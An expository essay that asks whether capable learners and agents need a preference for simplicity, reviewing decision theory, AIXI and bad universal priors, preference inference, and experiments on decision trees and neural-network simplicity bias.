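| Assumption about the truth | It involves finitely many effects | It is on the agent's list of theories |
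| Measure of success | Worst-case retractions, their timing and errors, for each number of effects | Share of correct predictions in the long run |
| What makes an answer simple | The structure of the question | Its place in any suitable ranking |
| Compared with | Every method that converges | Mainly an agent with no ranking |

Both arguments assume that the truth is among the learner's possible answers, but neither assumes that it is simple. Only Kelly proves that violating his razor makes a learner do worse, because he compares the Ockham method with every convergent alternative. Gilboa and Samuelson couldn't have shown this with their measure, since a finite number of extra mistakes doesn't change a long-run average.

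In a comment on Mayo's *More from the Foundations of Simplicity Workshop* (2012), the philosopher Malcolm Forster suggests that incompatible definitions of simplicity can be compatible in practice if each serves a different goal. That seems right here, but it also means neither argument supports the same simplicity preference for every learner.

For the truth table, neither argument gives a reason to prefer Copy. Suppose someone will eventually reveal the two missing rows. A learner that says "don't know yet" until then never has to retract anything, so all four remaining functions are equally simple by Kelly's measure, and following the razor means waiting. A learner that has to fill in the rows now can use a ranking, as Gilboa and Samuelson recommend, but their theorem is equally compatible with a ranking that puts Flip first.

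## What can be proven about agents that act

Gilboa and Samuelson's agent only makes predictions, so it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent that acts has a harder problem, because its actions affect what it sees. A robot that expects danger behind a door may never open it, and so never learn whether the danger is real.

### What a necessity theorem has to specify

A proof that every capable agent must use Occam's razor would need three parts:

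1. A set of environments. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. A standard of success that some agents fail to meet.
3. A behavioral test for using the razor, based on a measure of simplicity that the tester chooses in advance.

The theorem would then state that every agent that meets the standard in those environments passes the test.

The test has to be about behavior because the claim covers agents of every design, including those whose inner workings nobody can read. But actions depend on the stakes as well as beliefs. People buy fire insurance, for example, even though they don't expect a fire. To find out which of two hypotheses an agent favors, a tester would have to reward it equally for being right about either one. Even then, the tester can learn only so much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* derives bounds on how well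 anyone can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its past behavior, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

### Undominated choices and their priors

The statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem of roughly this form in the 1940s. For example, suppose the truth table describes the sensors on a pump, and an output of 1 means the pipe is blocked. The controller must act when the first input is 0 and the other two are 1, a row it has not seen. The pipe is clear if the true rule is Copy or Off, and blocked if it is On or Flip. The values in this table are invented.

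| Action | Value if the pipe is clear | Value if it is blocked | Best action if the probability of a blockage is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | below 29% |
| Half speed | 80 | 50 | between 29% and 56% |
| Quarter speed | 60 | 45 | never |
| Stop | 55 | 70 | above 56% |

Half speed is better than quarter speed whether or not the pipe is blocked, so quarter speed is dominated. An action is dominated if some other action is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should discard dominated actions if identifying them takes no time or other resources.

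By Wald's complete class theorem, if there are finitely many possibilities and the agent may choose at random between actions, every undominated rule for choosing is the best one according to some prior. In the pump example, we can plot each action as a point, with its two values as coordinates. The undominated choices lie along the upper right edge of the region these points span, and at any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses the same geometry for larger problems, with hyperplanes instead of lines.

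Wald's theorem applies to any finite set of possibilities, and its standard excludes some agents, such as one that runs the pump at quarter speed. But it shows only that the other agents act as if they had a prior, which could be any prior. With a probability of 0.7 on Copy and 0.1 on each of the other rules, the chance of a blockage is 20% and the best action is to run the pump at full speed. With 0.7 on Flip instead, the chance is 80% and the best action is to stop the pump. Both actions are undominated, so the theorem supports them equally.

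### An agent with the Solomonoff prior

Marcus Hutter used the Solomonoff prior to fill the gap that Wald left. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), he described AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI uses this prior to weigh every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and those in the distant future count for less.

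The guarantee for AIXI's actions is much weaker than the one for Solomonoff's predictions. If an environment has a 20-bit program, a predictor makes at most about 20 errors, because each error at least halves the weight of the programs that match the data. But an agent's best action may have only a small chance of success, so it learns little from failing. Hutter could prove only that each error eliminates at least one program, which allows about a million errors for a 20-bit environment.

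He wrote that he had "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that better bounds exist. But for some environments, the bounds can't be much better. For example, an agent that must find a 20-bit password, and learns only whether each attempt was right, may need a million attempts.

### How a short program can paralyze AIXI

The choice of reference language matters far more for AIXI than for a predictor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show that the wrong one can make AIXI follow almost any policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history). They call the prior that does this dogmatic, and construct it as follows:

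1. Choose any policy that a computer could carry out, such as "always do nothing".
2. Define a trap environment. It behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 forever.
3. Give the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

If ε is 0.01, the trap starts out a hundred times as probable as the ordinary mixture. The two make identical predictions while the agent does nothing, so no observation can change those odds. The agent therefore assigns a 99% probability to never getting any reward again if it acts. Its expected reward from acting is below 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum reward. The agent will do nothing as long as it expects inaction to earn more than 0.01.

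This agent still uses Occam's razor. It gives every computable environment a positive weight based on program length on a universal computer, and the trap has a short program on that computer. So using the razor isn't enough to make an agent capable.

Leike and Hutter agree that such a rigged computer should count as unnatural, but it is hard to exclude by the usual method, which is to require short interpreters between computers. When ε is 0.01, an interpreter of about seven bits lets the rigged computer run the ordinary one's programs, and the interpreter in the other direction is also short if the chosen policy is simple. A predictor with such a prior would have a total loss at most eight bits higher than with the ordinary mixture. It sees the data whatever it predicts, so it soon corrects its mistake, whereas AIXI never takes the action that would show there is no trap.

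They also construct an indifference prior, which makes every policy equally good. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and cares only about the next 100 steps. The rigged computer reads 100 random bits before the rest of its program, one for each step, and swaps the agent's action whenever the bit is 1. Whichever action the agent chooses, the environment receives each of the two with probability one half. The earlier bits don't help predict the later ones, so all policies have the same expected reward. This example is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic prior, since every program on that computer must be longer than 100 bits, and the construction fails if the agent starts to care about more steps.

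The dogmatic prior affects Bayesian agents in general, not only AIXI. Leike and Hutter mention two exceptions. An agent that predicts a sequence and cares only about its next reward still succeeds, because a later punishment can't deter it. The problem also disappears if the agent can recover from every mistake and looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### A standard that every policy meets

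Before these results, one argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality is Wald's idea of an undominated rule applied to policies.

Leike and Hutter show that when the environments include all computable ones, *every* policy is Pareto optimal. Take any policy, however foolish, and a rival that supposedly dominates it:

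1. The two policies must differ somewhere, so find a history after which they choose different actions.
2. Define an environment that first reproduces this history. If the agent then takes the foolish policy's action, it receives a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it receives 0 forever.
3. This environment is computable, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.
4. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the foolish policy after all.

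*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to policies that choose actions at random. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality fails the second requirement for a necessity theorem.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does exclude some policies, but which ones depends on the reference computer. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference computer as AIXI. With a suitably chosen computer, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary computer.

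One standard avoids these problems. It requires an agent's average performance to approach the best possible, and BayesExp, an agent due to Tor Lattimore that adds extra exploration, meets it whatever reference computer it uses. But the best possible is measured from the agent's current situation, so an agent can meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action earns nothing, since no action there is better than any other. The agent also has to try actions that it predicts will probably be disastrous. Leike and Hutter end by asking what a good standard for general agents would be.

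Goertzel takes Hutter's work on AIXI to show that an agent with vast computing power and time benefits from favoring simple models of its environment. The dogmatic prior shows that this isn't true for every measure of simplicity.

### Acting without choosing a hypothesis

AIXI keeps all the hypotheses but needs a prior to weigh them. Dominitz and Manski propose keeping every plausible hypothesis that fits the data, which can be done without a prior. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski asks whether using simplicity to pick one hypothesis leads to good decisions, and says he knows of no work in the philosophy of science that addresses the question.

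Once an agent has discarded the dominated actions, it needs some way to choose among the rest. One option is minimax regret. The regret of an action is the difference between its value and that of the best action in the same circumstances, and the agent picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the pump, this gives:

| Action | Regret if the pipe is clear | Regret if it is blocked | Largest regret |
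|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Half speed | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Stop | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The agent runs the pump at half speed, which is not the best action under any of the four rules. Full speed is best if Copy or Off is true, and stopping is best if On or Flip is true. An agent that picked one rule and took the best action under it would never choose half speed, however it ranked the rules.

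An observer could still describe this agent as Bayesian, because half speed is the best action for anyone who puts the chance of a blockage between 29% and 56%. But the agent didn't use any such probability, and it made no difference which rule was simplest.

Other criteria besides minimax regret are reasonable. An agent that wanted the best worst-case value would stop the pump, because stopping is worth at least 55 and half speed might be worth only 50. Dominitz and Manski accept that no single method is best, and quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

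A bigger difficulty is that the method needs a short list of possibilities. Suppose the list contains every computable environment. In one of them, going left at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. Every deterministic policy has the largest possible regret in one of these two environments, so minimax regret ranks all such policies equally. Someone has to shorten the list first, which takes an inductive bias, but that bias can come from knowledge of pumps and needn't involve simplicity.

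### The weakest rule instead of the shortest

Bennett thinks agents should have a general preference for weaker hypotheses, instead of simpler ones. A hypothesis is weaker if it leaves more possibilities open. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he treats a hypothesis as a statement made up of facts. Its description length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it, including itself. Short statements aren't always weak. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is short but rules out nearly everything.

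Suppose a delivery robot has found two rules that have both worked for every delivery so far. Six new requirements might be added to its job later.

| | "Use the elevator" | "Use the stairs, or the outside ramp when the stairs are closed" |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements it could meet | Heavy loads, roof deliveries | Power cuts, fire drills, elevator repairs, quiet hours |
| Weakness, counted in requirements | 2 | 4 |
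| Combinations of requirements it could meet | 4 of 64 | 16 of 64 |

Each requirement may or may not arise, which makes 64 combinations. If the combinations are equally likely, the longer rule has a 25% chance of still working and the shorter one has about a 6% chance. An agent using Occam's razor would pick the elevator, and Bennett's agent would pick the stairs.

*The Wrong Razor* states that choosing the weakest correct rule is the best policy if the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of new requirements depends only on how many it contains. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If heavy loads and roof deliveries each have a 90% chance of arising and the other four requirements each have a 10% chance, all independently, the elevator rule has a 66% chance of still working and the stairs rule has a 1% chance.

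Exchangeability also depends on how we divide up the requirements. If we replaced "heavy loads" with ten weight classes, the elevator rule could meet eleven requirements and the stairs rule only four, so the elevator rule would become the weaker one. Bennett argues that weakness, unlike description length, stays the same under any recoding. That is true when recoding only renames the requirements, but splitting them changes the count. He can reply that an agent's body and situation determine the right list, but then the theorem needs that list as an extra premise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that Bennett's framework relies on exchangeability and on further assumptions about representation and incentives.

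The 2023 paper uses a flawed example to show that the shortest hypothesis needn't be the weakest. Bennett compares the one-fact statement {z} with the two-fact statement {j, k}. He lists six full statements, of which two contain z and four contain both j and k. But by his definition, every part of a possible statement is also a statement. When those parts are counted too, 112 statements contain z and only 77 contain both j and k, so the shorter hypothesis is also the weaker one. The claim still holds, because other examples do fit the definition.

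He also compared the two preferences in a small experiment on binary arithmetic. With 14 of the 16 possible examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis recovered the whole operation in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the rates were 11% and 10%.

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, suggests that shorter hypotheses appear to succeed because of the vocabulary we use to express them. In a language with a separate word for every possible set of circumstances, one word could express any rule, so all rules would be equally simple. Real vocabularies are limited, and creatures with goals tend to keep short expressions for the weak, versatile rules they use most. Simplicity and success would then go together without one causing the other.

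Weakness doesn't help us choose between Copy, Off, On and Flip in the truth table, because each allows exactly one output in every row, making them equally weak. A weaker rule would allow either output in the missing rows, which gives the same answer as reporting all the hypotheses that fit.

### A necessity theorem that works

Some theorems do show that every capable agent must have a certain property. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They assume the following:

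- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving from one state to another never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and its choices aren't random.
- Someone can give the agent goals that consist of a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
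- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. A tester has the agent press button A or button B, then pull the lever 100 times. If it pressed A, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed B, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chance of success by choosing the button more likely to succeed.

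If k is 20, button B succeeds about 98% of the time. If k is 40, button A succeeds about 99% of the time. A competent agent will switch from B to A when k is near 30, so we can estimate the 30% probability from where it switches. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, the estimate is off by at most five percentage points. With 10,000 pulls, it is off by at most half a point.

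The tester never looks inside the agent, and the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are rational. Richens and colleagues contrast it with the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. The 1970 theorem shows only that the controller's choices aren't random, and a controller that always did the same thing would satisfy it.

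The new theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, since they can act optimally without revealing anything about the probabilities. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For randomizing agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

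### Why an accurate model need not be a simple one

The world-model theorem has all three parts of a necessity theorem, with "contains an accurate model" in place of "uses the razor". But it doesn't support the razor, because the model only has to match the environment, and the error formula has no term for the model's length. For example, if Flip describes the pump, a competent controller's model has to agree with Flip.

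The theorem also applies to agents that already perform well, regardless of how they learned. If one agent considered short models first and another considered long ones first, but both ended up with the same policy, a tester would recover the same model from each.

To prove anything about the razor, we would need a standard of capability for agents that are still learning, and we could easily choose one that assumes the conclusion. For example, suppose we call a predictor capable only if its total log loss on every computable sequence is at most L + 10 bits, where L is the length of the sequence's shortest program. This requires the predictor to give the data a probability of at least 2^(−(L + 10)), so by definition every capable predictor gives high probabilities to sequences with short programs.

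This theorem is valid and shows that capable predictors must favor simplicity, and its proof takes one line. But the standard for capability requires fewer errors on sequences with shorter programs, so it builds in the preference. For any finite set of sequences, we could instead require fewer errors on those with longer programs and prove that capable predictors must favor complexity.

### When the simplest explanation of behavior is wrong

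An agent that works for people may have to infer what they want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong show that Occam's razor can't solve this problem, even if the agent knows what a person would do in every situation.

They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The agent sees only the resulting behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. Consider someone who eats cake every day and says they want to be healthier:

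| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Health, and some cake | Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure |
| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the most rewarding action |
| Nothing | Does the same things whatever they want |
| To avoid everything they do | Always takes the least rewarding action |

All four explanations fit the person's behavior perfectly, and observing more of it cannot tell them apart. The razor favors the last three, although most people would accept the first. Any explanation that produces the full behavior has to contain about as much information as the behavior does. The last three add only a few bits because their planners are trivial. The first needs extra bits to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes.

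Suppose the behavior takes 1,000 bits to describe, a trivial explanation takes 1,020, and the sensible one takes 1,200. A learner that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit would consider the trivial explanation about 10⁵⁴ times as probable as the sensible one.

Excluding trivial explanations wouldn't be enough. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation, we get a person who wants the opposite but always chooses as if they didn't. This explanation predicts the same behavior and is only slightly longer, so Occam's razor would give an AI little basis for choosing between helping the person and doing the reverse of what they want.

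Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the argument depends on the reference language. But their proof requires only that simple operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs, and they argue that this should be true in any reasonable language.

Mindermann and Armstrong's result is about whether the razor is sufficient, so it doesn't refute the claim that capable agents need it. But it describes a task for which a capable agent needs an additional inductive bias, which they call a normative assumption. An example is an assumption about which kinds of behavior count as mistakes. They conclude that humans must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

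## Experiments that vary a learner's preference for simplicity

The theorems leave open whether a preference for simple hypotheses helps on the problems people give to machines. Researchers can test this by making a learner's preference stronger or weaker and comparing its errors on new cases. Because such a test covers only a few learners and tasks, it can show that the preference helps on particular tasks, under a particular measure of simplicity, but not that every learner needs it. However, a single learner that makes fewer errors with a weaker preference is enough to refute the claim that simpler is always better.

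### Bigger decision trees with the same fit

A decision tree labels a case using a series of questions about it. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. C4.5, a widely used program from the 1990s, learns such trees from data and stops adding questions once the tree fits the training examples well enough.

Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, used C4.5 to test what he called the Occam thesis. According to this thesis, if two plausible classifiers give the same label to every training example, the simpler one will usually be more accurate on new cases. He wrote a program, C4.5X, that makes a finished tree more complex without changing how it labels any training example.

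He illustrates the idea with ten training examples, each with two measurements, A and B. The three examples with A at most 5 are positive, and the other seven are negative. C4.5 builds a tree with one question, whether A is at most 5. But all five examples with B above 5 are negative, so it's unclear how to classify a new case in which A is 3 and B is 8. No training example has both A at most 5 and B above 5.

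C4.5's tree labels the new case positive. C4.5X scores the evidence for each label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of examples that share some property with the new case and P is the number of those with that label. The three positive examples with low A give the positive label a score of 4/5, or 0.80. The five negative examples with high B give the negative label 6/7, or 0.86. C4.5X therefore adds a question about B and labels the region negative. It assumes that similar cases tend to have the same label.

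Webb ran both programs on 13 datasets, most of them medical. He split each dataset at random 100 times, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. He repeated the comparison with pruned trees, from which C4.5 had removed some branches to simplify them. In most cases, C4.5X increased the number of nodes (questions and leaves) by about half.

The bigger trees had higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 datasets, with or without pruning. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant gain and two a significant loss. Both losses were on a thyroid dataset, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points, and the average was about 0.7 points for unpruned trees and 0.4 for pruned ones.

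This is good evidence against the Occam thesis as Webb states it, but it doesn't show that complexity itself is useful. His results for a diabetes dataset show why:

| Tree | Average number of nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 165 | 70.2% |
| Unpruned, with Webb's branches | 239 | 71.3% |
| Pruned | 112 | 72.2% |
| Pruned, with Webb's branches | 164 | 72.8% |

Pruning removed about a third of the nodes and raised accuracy by two points. Adding Webb's branches to the pruned tree made it as big as the original tree, but 2.6 points more accurate. So the number of nodes by itself tells us little about accuracy. Across all the datasets, pruning raised C4.5's accuracy on nine and lowered it on one. (This isn't a test of the Occam thesis, because pruning changes how well a tree fits the training data.)

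Webb's experiment is evidence against the claim that a learner's bias has to favor small trees, but not against the claim that a learner needs some bias, because Webb replaced one inductive bias with another.

He also describes earlier experiments by Murphy and Pazzani, who found that on some artificial tasks the simplest trees that fit the data did worse than slightly bigger ones. Murphy later showed that a bias towards simple trees worked well when a simple tree described the target best, and likewise for complex trees.

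### Changing a network's prior

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in neural networks. Their paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, is the published version of their study of functions with seven binary inputs.

They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and estimated each network's prior from the functions it computed under 100 million random settings of its weights. Each function is a string of 128 outputs, one for each row of the truth table. They measured its complexity with a version of Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. The function that copies the first input, for example, gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which is very easy to compress. The measure depends on the order of the rows, but they report that other measures give similar results.

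Earlier researchers had found that neural networks with random weights favor simple functions. They couldn't change this preference much, though, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they predict well. Mingard and colleagues were able to vary the preference by using networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. They drew the weights from a bell curve centered on zero and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8. When the standard deviation is large, these networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and their preference for simple functions weakens.

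With the more usual ReLU units, changing the spread makes almost no difference.

### When a strong preference is still too weak

Even at a spread of 8, the network is strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gives the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Yet random weights nearly always produce a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous.

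The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At a spread of 1, the probability of each individual function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

Suppose a function of K bits has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the preference for simplicity. The table shows how delicate this balance is by comparing functions of 20 bits with functions of 120 bits.

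| Strength α | One 20-bit function against one 120-bit function | All 20-bit functions against all 120-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equally likely | 10³⁰ times less likely |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁵ times more likely | 10¹⁵ times less likely |
| 0.9 | 10²⁷ times more likely | 1,024 times less likely |
| 1 | 10³⁰ times more likely | equally likely |
| 1.1 | 10³³ times more likely | 1,024 times more likely |

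A learner with a strength of 0.9 favors the simpler of any two functions by an enormous margin, as Occam's razor recommends. But the function it starts with is still about a thousand times as likely to be one of the 120-bit functions as one of the 20-bit functions. Mingard and colleagues remark in their preprint that a modestly weaker bias "might still qualify as Occam's razor" and yet perform dramatically worse. So it is often more useful to ask how strongly a learner prefers simplicity than whether it does.

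### Simple and complex targets

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 rows until they got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. The researchers repeated this from 1,000 random starting points.

On simple targets, the networks with a spread of 8 made significantly more errors than those with a spread of 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The networks with a spread of 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 usually learned a more complex one.

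By the no-free-lunch theorem, the two kinds of network have the same average error over all possible targets. The kind that does better on simple targets must therefore do worse on others, but the extra error would be very hard to detect. At most about one in 10¹⁹ of these functions has a description of 64 bits or less, so the extra error is spread over a vast number of complex targets.

In another test, the researchers gave the learners 100 rows and discarded any function above a chosen limit on complexity. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the data. Error was lowest when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, a learner that picked fitting functions at random made steadily more errors, while the network with a spread of 1 hardly got worse. A small hypothesis class wasn't necessary for this network because it could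 represent complex functions but rarely produced them.

A skeptic could object that the spread of the starting weights might also affect how well training works. To address this, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict what the trained networks would learn without using any information about the training method:

1. They took the measured probability that a network with random weights produces a function at each level of complexity.
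2. They calculated how likely functions at that level are to fit the training data. A function that is wrong on 10% of all rows, for example, fits 64 random examples about 0.1% of the time.
3. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they had found at each level, and multiplied it by the probability from step 1.

The predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network. This is fairly strong evidence that the prior, rather than a side effect on training, explains most of the difference between them.

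The evidence from images is less direct, because these problems were too big for the researchers to repeat the full calculation. They trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing the spread or the number of layers generally raised the error on new images. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, the difference between the networks narrowed.

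They also couldn't make the preference much stronger than it is at a spread of 1, so the experiments mainly show what happens when it weakens. They expect that too strong a preference would make complex functions hard to find. They set out to explain why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others, and they think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases.

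### Letting the task choose the bias

Each unit in a network applies an activation function to the sum of its inputs. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and others examined networks with random weights and concluded that a preference for simplicity depends on components such as ReLU and is not inherent to neural networks.

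Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the preference for simplicity does harm. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, they let a program design a new activation function for each task. The function is a line through about 50 adjustable points, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. The program trains a network with one version of the function, tests it on held-out data, adjusts the points to improve the result, and starts again with new random weights. The researchers then train a fresh network with the final version and compare it with a ReLU network.

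They measure complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up how much the network's output rises and falls along the way, compared with a straight line between the two end values.

On four standard image collections, the new functions classified images only slightly better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended very close to GeLU, a smoother version that many networks already use. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had found nearly the best choice for these tasks by trial and error.

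The results changed when the network had to predict each image's class *number* from the same images. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, a T-shirt is class 0 and a shirt is class 6, so two similar pictures can require very different outputs, which a function that changes gradually has trouble producing.

| Task | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with the function learned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Class numbers, MNIST (digits) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
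| Class numbers, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Class numbers, SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Class numbers, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| Average of 22 algorithmic tasks | 19.9% | 54.0% |

The better networks on the class-number tasks also computed more complex functions. But an activation function that helped on one dataset often reduced accuracy on another. With the activation function learned on CIFAR-10, accuracy on MNIST fell from 76.7% to 57.6%. In eight of the twelve cases where an activation function was used on a dataset other than the one it was learned on, it did worse than ReLU. So these results don't show that networks should generally prefer complexity.

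Results on tabular data were also mixed. On 16 real datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly when one column crosses a threshold. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some, simple functions were best and ReLU networks did quite well.

### Is modular addition complex?

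The biggest improvement was on the algorithmic tasks. In one, the network has to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27. With a learned activation function that looked like a sine wave, the network reached high accuracy about ten times faster than with ReLU. A single function learned on all 22 tasks together did even better than the separate ones, averaging 61.5% accuracy.

Teney and colleagues count these as tasks that need more complex functions. That is reasonable by their measure, because the output keeps jumping back to zero as the inputs grow. But a program for the task takes one short line, so by description length it is among the simplest things a network could learn. The result is evidence against preferring smooth functions but not against preferring short programs, which might work very well here.

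There are other reasons to be cautious about the explanation. The search selected for accuracy, not complexity, so it may have improved other things as well. On the house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity, which the researchers take as a sign that other aspects of the bias matter. They also used small, basic networks and did not try the method on large models. Still, the improvements don't seem to be luck. In a check with smaller networks on the clothing images, accuracy over ten random starts averaged 57.2% with a learned function and 53.1% with ReLU, and varied by only about half a point between runs.

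Teney and colleagues accept that the usual preference for simplicity is very effective on average, which fits the finding that it helps on simple targets and stops helping on complex ones. Even image classification may be too broad to generalize about, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines the preference's effect on different types of image task separately.

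### When the simpler pattern is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity can also make a network learn the wrong thing. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, either part was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label.

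A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph, but with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

The training data don't determine which part of the collage is the right one to use, just as the six observed rows don't determine the two missing ones. Using the digit is a mistake only if the user cares about the photograph. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on a superficial pattern that will fail elsewhere. The paper proposes a bias against simple solutions to such problems and uses a small network to detect when a dataset contains a shortcut.

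### Do real datasets have simple labels?

If a preference for simplicity works well on average, the likely reason is that the problems people work on have a lot of structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this by compressing the labels of real datasets:

1. Train a network to predict the labels.
2. Encode the labels with a code built from the network's predictions, so that likelier labels take fewer bits.
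3. Add the size of the compressed network and of the decoding program.
4. Compare the total with the size of a plain list of the labels.

Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes takes about 166,000 bits. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network's predictions reduce this to 25,000 bits, and that the network and decoder take another 60,000. The total is 85,000 bits, a saving of 81,000. The chance that random labels could be compressed this much is less than one in 2^80,000.

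Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried could be compressed into far less space than a plain list of the labels would take. These datasets are therefore very different from the typical ones in the no-free-lunch theorem.

This is convincing evidence of structure, but weaker evidence about simplicity than it seems. As with PAC learners, the compression may be only a by-product of predicting well. The paper's own inequality implies that any network that predicts labels better than chance will compress them, given enough examples.

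The datasets are also not a random sample of the world's problems. Webb had pointed out that people design learning tasks, choosing measurements they expect to be related to the labels. Most researchers wouldn't be bothered if their programs failed to predict randomly generated labels. This selection makes the results a poor guide to nature as a whole, though they may still be a good guide to the tasks people will give an AI.

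### One network for unrelated problems

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a bias designed for one kind of data could be useful for another. Convolutional networks are built for images and detect patterns among neighboring pixels. The researchers gave them tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turning each column into a pixel. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels in these images had no special relationship.

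They attribute this almost entirely to a preference for low complexity, because a bound based on the networks' compressed size came close to their actual error. That seems too strong. The bound explains why a network that fits the data and compresses well should also predict well, but it doesn't show that a simplicity preference led training to that network. To show this, an experimenter would have to weaken the preference and see whether accuracy fell. Predicting well also doesn't mean predicting as well as possible, and on Teney's tables the ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees.

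Two further experiments added an explicit preference for simplicity. In one, the researchers fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its higher-degree terms. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and at least as well as an unrestricted high-degree one when data were plentiful. In the other, they combined the outputs of a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with those of a large one, which did better on a big dataset. They penalized the large network's share, so the combination relied on the small network unless the data favored the large one. The combination worked well on both the small datasets and the big one.

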